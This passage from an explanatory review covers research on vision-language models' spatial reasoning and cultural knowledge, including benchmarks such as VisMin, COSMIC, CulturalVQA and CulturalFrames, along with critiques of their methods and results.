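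CLIP's 1.5% on spatial relations is far worse than guessing, as one would expect from a model that ignores position. Such a model picks the same caption for both images, so it gets one right and one wrong and receives no credit, while random guessing sometimes gets everything right.

The training set contained 64,392 items produced by the same process, but without the human checks. Training on it made CLIP a good deal better at counting but no better at judging position. Idefics2, an open 8-billion-parameter VLM that produces text, improved on both. One possible reason is that CLIP has to compress the whole image into a single list of numbers before comparing it with the caption, whereas Idefics2 can refer back to the image as it processes the words.

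These gains partly reflect familiarity with the test. On What'sUp and VSR, two spatial benchmarks from other researchers, Idefics2 gained only 6 and 3 points. The counting items may also give away the answer, because the edited image always has fewer objects and the erasure may leave traces. But CLIP's accuracy on CountBench, an outside test, rose from 33.7% to 49.8%, so it did learn something more general about counting.

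VisMin addresses only part of the criticism. Each edited caption is now correct for one of the two images, so a model can no longer do well by rejecting anything that looks edited. But a change in wording always comes with a change in the image. Awal and colleagues told their language model to avoid synonyms, so a model can't learn from the data that "holding" and "grasping" describe the same picture. They also didn't test rewordings that keep the meaning.

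The other complaint about hard negatives is that they weaken ordinary object recognition. Zhang and colleagues found a drop of less than a point on ImageNet, but they trained a new classifier on top of the model, which can hide damage to the link between images and words. Awal and colleagues tested that link directly, using zero-shot classification with a larger CLIP. The original model scored 75.5%, NegCLIP 65.5% and the VisMin version 68.2%, so image-side negatives reduced the loss from 10 points to about 7.

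The models in the table are from 2024 or earlier, and image editing has improved since. For *MinCU*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana 2 to make 2,000 test pairs with the same four kinds of change. They report that even the strongest closed models struggle. But their task is harder than VisMin's, because a model must describe the change and draw a box around it in both images, so the result doesn't show that current models still fail at matching captions to images.

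### Two views of one room

The group's 2026 work on space uses harder problems, in which no single image contains the answer. COSMIC, which Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) present in *Communicating about Space*, gives two copies of a model different views of the same computer-generated room. One copy, the Answerer, receives a question. The other, the Helper, doesn't, and the two exchange messages for up to ten rounds before the Answerer replies. The benchmark has 899 scenes and 1,250 questions, divided equally among five tasks:

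- finding an object that appears in both views
- counting objects without counting shared ones twice
- judging which object is nearest to or farthest from another
- working out the direction of an object that only the Helper can see
- deciding whether a map of the room is correct

The direction task requires a change of viewpoint. Suppose the Answerer has to say where the desk is from its own perspective. The Answerer's image shows a table 3 metres straight ahead, with a lamp to the right of it. The Helper's image shows the same table and lamp, but with the lamp to the left of the table. It also shows the desk, 3 metres to the left of the table and 3 metres farther away.

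The order of the lamp and table is reversed, so the Helper and the Answerer are facing each other. The Helper's left is therefore the Answerer's right, and anything beyond the table from the Helper's position is on the Answerer's side of it. So the desk is 3 metres to the right of the table and 3 metres closer to the Answerer, which puts it directly to the Answerer's right. A model that copies the Helper's "left" gets this wrong. So does a model that swaps left and right but ignores the distance, because it would answer "front-right".

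On a sample of 250 questions, pairs of people answered 95% correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro with thinking (extra reasoning before each message), reached 72%. On the full benchmark it scored 92% at finding shared objects but only 46% on direction, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.2 with thinking did slightly better on direction, at 52%. On maps, even the best models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 94%. Thinking raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on distance from 58% to 74%, but didn't help with direction or maps.

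Conversation accounts for some of the difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash with thinking scored 78% when a single copy received both images, compared with 68% when two copies had to talk. Even 78% is well below what human pairs scored through conversation alone. The human pairs also used fewer than half as many words as the models on average.

Sikarwar and colleagues read 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed conversations and classified the errors. About 46% were failures to match objects across the two views, such as treating two similar cabinets as one. Another 34% were mistakes about layout or perspective, and the remaining 20% were misperceived objects or colours. The study dates from March 2026 and has no scores for the successors of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the 23-point gap with people may well have narrowed.

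### Making a model use its own drawing

People often solve such problems by picturing the room. In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) tried to get BAGEL, an open model that can generate both images and text, to do something similar. Given two views and a question, the model draws an intermediate image and then answers. With ordinary training, it learned to produce plausible drawings but made little use of them, because it could still answer from the original views.

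Their remedy, View Dropout, hides a rectangle covering half of one view from the answer step during training. The drawing step still gets both complete views, so the hidden content can reach the answer only through the drawing. The model first has to learn to draw something useful, so the hiding starts after 500 training steps and gradually becomes more frequent over the next 1,500.

To check whether the drawing mattered, Yang and colleagues let each trained model draw and then blocked the answer step from reading the drawing. Accuracy fell on three of four benchmarks for the model trained with View Dropout, but hardly changed for the one with ordinary training.

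The training set has 7,921 questions about computer-generated rooms, covering every COSMIC task except maps. After training, BAGEL's average accuracy on five benchmarks of real-world images rose from 33.3% to 40.0%. Of this 6.7-point gain, 1.8 points came from training on the questions without any drawing, 2.5 from adding panorama drawing, and 2.4 from adding View Dropout. More than half of the gain came from BLINK, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 62.4%. On MMSI-Bench, accuracy fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.0%.

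On COSMIC's own images, by contrast, training BAGEL without drawings was enough to raise its accuracy from 26.4% to 80.6%. Most of what it learned from this training was evidently specific to the artificial rooms.

Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of drawing. A panorama joins both views into one wide image, a top-down image shows the room from a high corner, and a point-matching image puts coloured markers on objects that appear in both views. They also gave a separate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, drawings as a third image on COSMIC questions, using both perfect renderings and BAGEL's attempts.

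| Drawing | Real-world accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Real-world accuracy, View Dropout (%) | Change for Qwen with a perfect drawing (points) | Change for Qwen with BAGEL's drawing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panoramic | 37.6 | 40.0 | +10.8 | 0.0 |
| Top-down | 37.3 | 38.0 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Point-matching | 35.2 | 36.1 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that only the panorama is both informative and easy enough to learn. It is the best of the three, but the last column only weakly supports the claim that BAGEL has learned to draw it well. BAGEL's panoramas helped Qwen with counting, distance and direction but made it 13.7 points worse at finding shared objects, so Qwen gained nothing overall. A second drawing model, SenseNova-U1, improved only from 35.1% to 36.7% on the real-world tests.

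The May 2026 study didn't test the strongest commercial models. Its main outside comparison, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 37.0% on the real-world tests without this training. View Dropout is a promising way to get a model to use a drawing, but a score of 40% is still low.

### Is vision still the weak point?

In a more recent Google study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

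Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share partly depends on how many visual questions the exam contains, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising. Extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones, which is better evidence that vision is still a weak point. COSMIC's direction and map tasks had shown a similar limit eight months earlier, with older models.

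The 73% is consistent with the 20% of COSMIC errors that Sikarwar and colleagues attributed to perception, because they counted only misperceived objects and properties as perception errors. They had separate categories for errors in matching objects across views and in working out the layout of a room.

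## How well do the models represent different cultures?

The group has built two benchmarks that test models' cultural knowledge, such as what coral beads stand for in Nigeria. CulturalVQA tests models that answer questions about photographs, and CulturalFrames tests text-to-image models.

Both treat culture as the way of life that sets one group of people apart from others, and both use countries as the groups. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) divides what members of a culture share into concepts, such as the Persian bread lavash, and common sense, such as Germans' knowledge that couples waltz at weddings. CulturalVQA covers concepts through food, drink and clothing, and common sense through rituals and traditions.

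### Questions that insiders find easy

The group first had GPT-4 write the questions, but the model scored above 90% on those for some countries because most of them needed only a rough look at the image. So people from each of 11 countries wrote the questions. For a photograph from the web, they had to write a question that someone from their culture would find easy but an outsider couldn't answer. The question also had to need the image to answer and have a single correct answer. Annotators from the same country then supplied answers of one to three words, using local names where they exist ("naan", not "Indian bread"). The benchmark has 2,378 questions, each with one to five answers.

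Amazon's crowdworking platform had almost no active workers outside the US, Canada, India and Brazil, so the group recruited participants from other countries through Mila and Masakhane, an African language-technology organisation. In total, 66 people took part, with between 4 and 11 from each country.

One question asks what type of glass Turkish people use for the thing in the picture. The model has to recognise Turkish tea and recall how people serve it. The annotators' answer was "slim-waisted glass", and GPT-4o answered "tulip glass". LAVE, the group's own metric, uses GPT-4 to grade the answers, here without half marks. Awal and colleagues list this answer as a failure and say the model confused the tea glass with a beer glass. But English descriptions of Turkish tea often call the glass tulip-shaped, so GPT-4o may well have been right.

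The table gives accuracy in per cent for two commercial models and the best open one.

| Country | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | InternVL 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 76.4 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| Canada | 72.0 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| India | 69.7 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| USA | 66.8 | 62.2 | 71.4 |
| China | 65.2 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Germany | 61.5 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Turkey | 59.9 | 56.1 | 41.4 |
| Iran | 57.4 | 46.1 | 30.4 |
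| Ethiopia | 56.4 | 42.6 | 26.6 |
| Rwanda | 46.4 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Nigeria | 43.3 | 36.3 | 33.9 |

GPT-4o scores lowest on the African countries, but the rest of the order is harder to interpret because the questions aren't equally difficult. Brazil's, for instance, often needed only a coarse look at the image. Comparing the model with people helps. Awal and colleagues scored people's answers against those of their compatriots wherever a question had at least three answers. People scored 56% for Rwanda, 62% for Nigeria and over 80% for Iran. GPT-4o was about 10 points behind people in Rwanda, 18 in Nigeria and more than 22 in Iran, compared with less than 7 in Canada and the US. Much of Rwanda's low score reflects disagreement among Rwandans, for example over where farmers mostly grow a certain crop.

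GPT-4o did best on rituals, at about 63%, and scored about 55% on clothing. The paper's abstract lists clothing as one of the stronger topics, which is true of InternVL but not of GPT-4o. The lead on rituals came partly from easy questions, such as recognising Christmas decorations. Within rituals, GPT-4o got 87% of questions about celebrations right but only 59% of those about beliefs and customs. When asked what Nigerian coral beads are a sign of, it answered "coral beads", while the annotators had written that they symbolise royalty.

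These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer GPT-5 scored 74.7% on CVQA, a similar benchmark from other researchers. The best result in the original CVQA paper was 48.7%. CVQA is multiple-choice, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table, but the improvement is large.

Their main experiment suggests that some of this ability is fragile. They took photographs of dishes, clothes and musical instruments, pasted a small foreign flag into the corner, and asked 14 model configurations to name the object and its country of origin. The flag reduced accuracy by up to 18.4%, and a foreign landmark reduced it by up to 6.9%. The countries where GPT-5 lost the most accuracy included several in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. CulturalVQA can't detect this weakness, since the surroundings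 in an ordinary photograph usually point to the right country.

### What a prompt leaves unsaid

For image generation, *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit expectations, which are stated in the prompt, from implicit ones, which a person from the culture would assume without being told. Its instructions to raters use the prompt "People offering flowers to Saraswati statue". The explicit expectations are people, flowers, the act of offering and a statue of Saraswati, the Hindu goddess of learning. The implicit ones include a temple or home altar, suitable clothes, and a goddess dressed in white with a veena (a stringed instrument) or a swan. A prompt for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding implies a sacred fire and a priest.

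The prompts come from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website, and cover greetings, etiquette, family, religion and significant dates. GPT-4o turned the site's paragraphs into short scenes, and three people from the relevant country voted on whether they might see each scene there. This left 983 prompts across 10 countries, and four models generated 3,637 images from them. Three people from the country rated each image, giving 1 for a full match with the prompt, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a poor one. For any score below 1, they also said whether the problem was explicit, implicit or both.

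The models missed cultural expectations 44% of the time, meaning that 44% of the ratings were below 1. The failure rates in the abstract, 68% for explicit expectations and 49% for implicit ones, are overlapping shares of that 44%, not of all ratings. Raters reported only explicit problems in 50.3% of the ratings below 1, only implicit problems in 31.2% and both in 17.9%. About 30% of all ratings therefore included an explicit problem, and about 22% included an implicit one.

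Some of the explicit failures have little to do with culture. In a picture meant to show German friends hugging at a café, for instance, a rater couldn't find the hug. Others require cultural knowledge, as when a model drew baozi, which are steamed buns, instead of the Chinese New Year dumplings it was asked for. About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit problems, compared with a third from Japan and Iran.

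GPT-Image had the highest average match, at 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 at 0.79, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.66 and Flux at 0.63. GPT-Image's errors were split about evenly between explicit and implicit, while most errors from the two weakest models were explicit. If later models have kept improving at following prompts, implicit expectations probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors. The 44% is an average over four ageing models, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

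### Why the automatic metrics fell short

Nayak and colleagues also tested whether existing metrics rank the images as people do, using a rank correlation with a maximum of 1. The best metrics for how well an image matches its prompt were UnifiedReward, at 0.31, and VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o, at 0.30. These scores were not far below the correlation between two human raters, which was only 0.38. The metrics did much worse on image quality, where one built for that purpose scored about zero.

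One reason is that some metrics can only cover expectations stated explicitly in the prompt. TIFA, for example, relies on questions drawn from the prompt, as does one of OPT2I's scores. VIEScore can also cover unstated expectations, but its explanations had little in common with people's complaints, averaging 2.19 out of 5 for overlap. One image was supposed to show a Japanese family eating osechi-ryori, the traditional New Year dishes. A rater objected that the food looked like sushi and that Japanese people don't whiten their faces for New Year, but VIEScore's explanation praised both the food and the setting.

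Giving VIEScore the human raters' guidelines only raised its correlation from 0.30 to 0.32, which suggests that a lack of knowledge limits it more than a lack of instructions. General training in judging images seems to help more. UnifiedReward, whose training didn't target culture, had a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built on.

To improve the generators' results, the group proposes having a language model add the missing details to the prompt. This raised the average score on 200 of the worst prompts from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. But the scores came from VIEScore, and some improvement was likely anyway because the researchers had selected prompts with low scores. Human ratings of the new images would be more convincing.

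### Google's part in the studies

A Google research grant funded both studies, and CulturalFrames also received Canadian public funding. Sjoerd van Steenkiste of Google Research and Lisa Anne Hendricks of Google DeepMind co-authored both papers, and Verena Rieser of DeepMind joined them for the second. Neither paper gives the grant's size or each author's contribution.

Google's models trailed OpenAI's in both studies, so the results show no sign of favouring Google. The group's connection to Google didn't bring it special access either. Imagen 3's safety filters blocked 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because of rules about depicting children. The group had asked for an exemption but didn't have one when it published.

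### Is a country a culture?

Both papers acknowledge that a country is a crude stand-in for a culture and that it overlooks minorities and diasporas. One CulturalVQA question asks for the local name of a drum in a Nigerian photograph. The answers were "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums". Ìlù is a Yoruba drum and Igba an Igbo one, so the annotators may have disagreed only because they came from different cultures. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) describe an image that was meant to show a person in Switzerland but showed them in Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German-speaking one, who recognised the mistake, gave it 1, a difference that the national average of 3.3 would hide.

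A second objection is that a few annotators can't represent a population. Iran's high agreement in CulturalVQA comes from four people, whom a member of the lab helped to recruit, so they may have more in common than their nationality. CulturalFrames had at least 25 raters per country, but only three for each image, and they often disagreed. Two Polish raters complained that the dumplings in a picture weren't proper pierogi, yet one gave it 0 and the other 0.5. Scores also varied with age; in Chile, raters aged 18 to 24 averaged 0.77 and those over 45 averaged 0.45. Nayak and colleagues reply that diverse raters naturally disagree and that their written reasons make the disagreement informative. That is a good defence of the written reasons, which are probably the most useful part of the dataset, but it doesn't make the country averages more reliable.

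Outside researchers also decide what to test. They had less control over the content of CulturalVQA, because its annotators wrote their own questions. However, the photographs came from English-language websites, and the answers had to be in Latin script. In CulturalFrames, local people could reject a prompt but not propose one. Its topics came from the Cultural Atlas, which exists to inform Australians about migrant communities in Australia.

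### Letting communities set the test

Kiden and colleagues had planned a benchmark of their own, but dropped it after participants in their workshops, especially specialists in culture, warned against a universal test. They instead developed a procedure in which evaluators write down their background and what they expect to see, rate several images per prompt, and then discuss them. The team and 16 outside evaluators tried this on 312 Gemini images for eight countries.

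They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images, compared with 10% to 16% for the models in CulturalFrames. The difference probably comes more from the method than from the models. Many of the prompts named little more than a theme and a country, which invites clichés, and a stereotype is easier to spot across several images than in one. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of showing raters a single image per prompt. The discussions also showed whether people found the images demeaning, which a count of stereotypes would not. The Swiss found every image stereotyped but none demeaning, since Switzerland promotes the same idealised picture to tourists, whereas Ugandans found 60% of theirs demeaning. However, the procedure groups people by country, with only a few from each, and requires a new round of discussion for every new model.

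In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to make community judgements repeatable by turning them into checklists. The 27 participants were blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They discussed pictures of two objects from each of these three communities. The resulting checklist for a guide cane, for example, says it must have white sections and a tip, and mustn't look like a wooden walking stick. A checklist generated by GPT-4o for a braille notetaker required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person.

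The checklists leave out anything participants strongly disagreed about, so they cover what participants broadly agreed on, not the full range of views. When GPT-4o applied the checklists, it agreed with a human marker on 78% to 88% of images, but it approved 17% of the pictures of a Keralan racing boat, none of which the human had approved.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) gives communities the most control. Three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the US, each chose 400 photographs showing how they want to be represented. A designated leader from each then rated up to 300 generated images, and the researchers trained a small model on each leader's ratings. On new images, the three models' rank correlations with the leaders' ratings were 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, compared with 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34 for the best standard metric.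 The models did better in all three cases, but the differences were not statistically significant. When used as filters, the trained models let through 20% to 50% of the images the leaders considered bad, whereas the same model without this training let through nearly all of them.

This approach addresses the objection that outsiders choose the categories, but it relies even more heavily on a few raters. The researchers defend using one person per community by saying that the leaders had first consulted their members. The leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated some images twice, and agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect.
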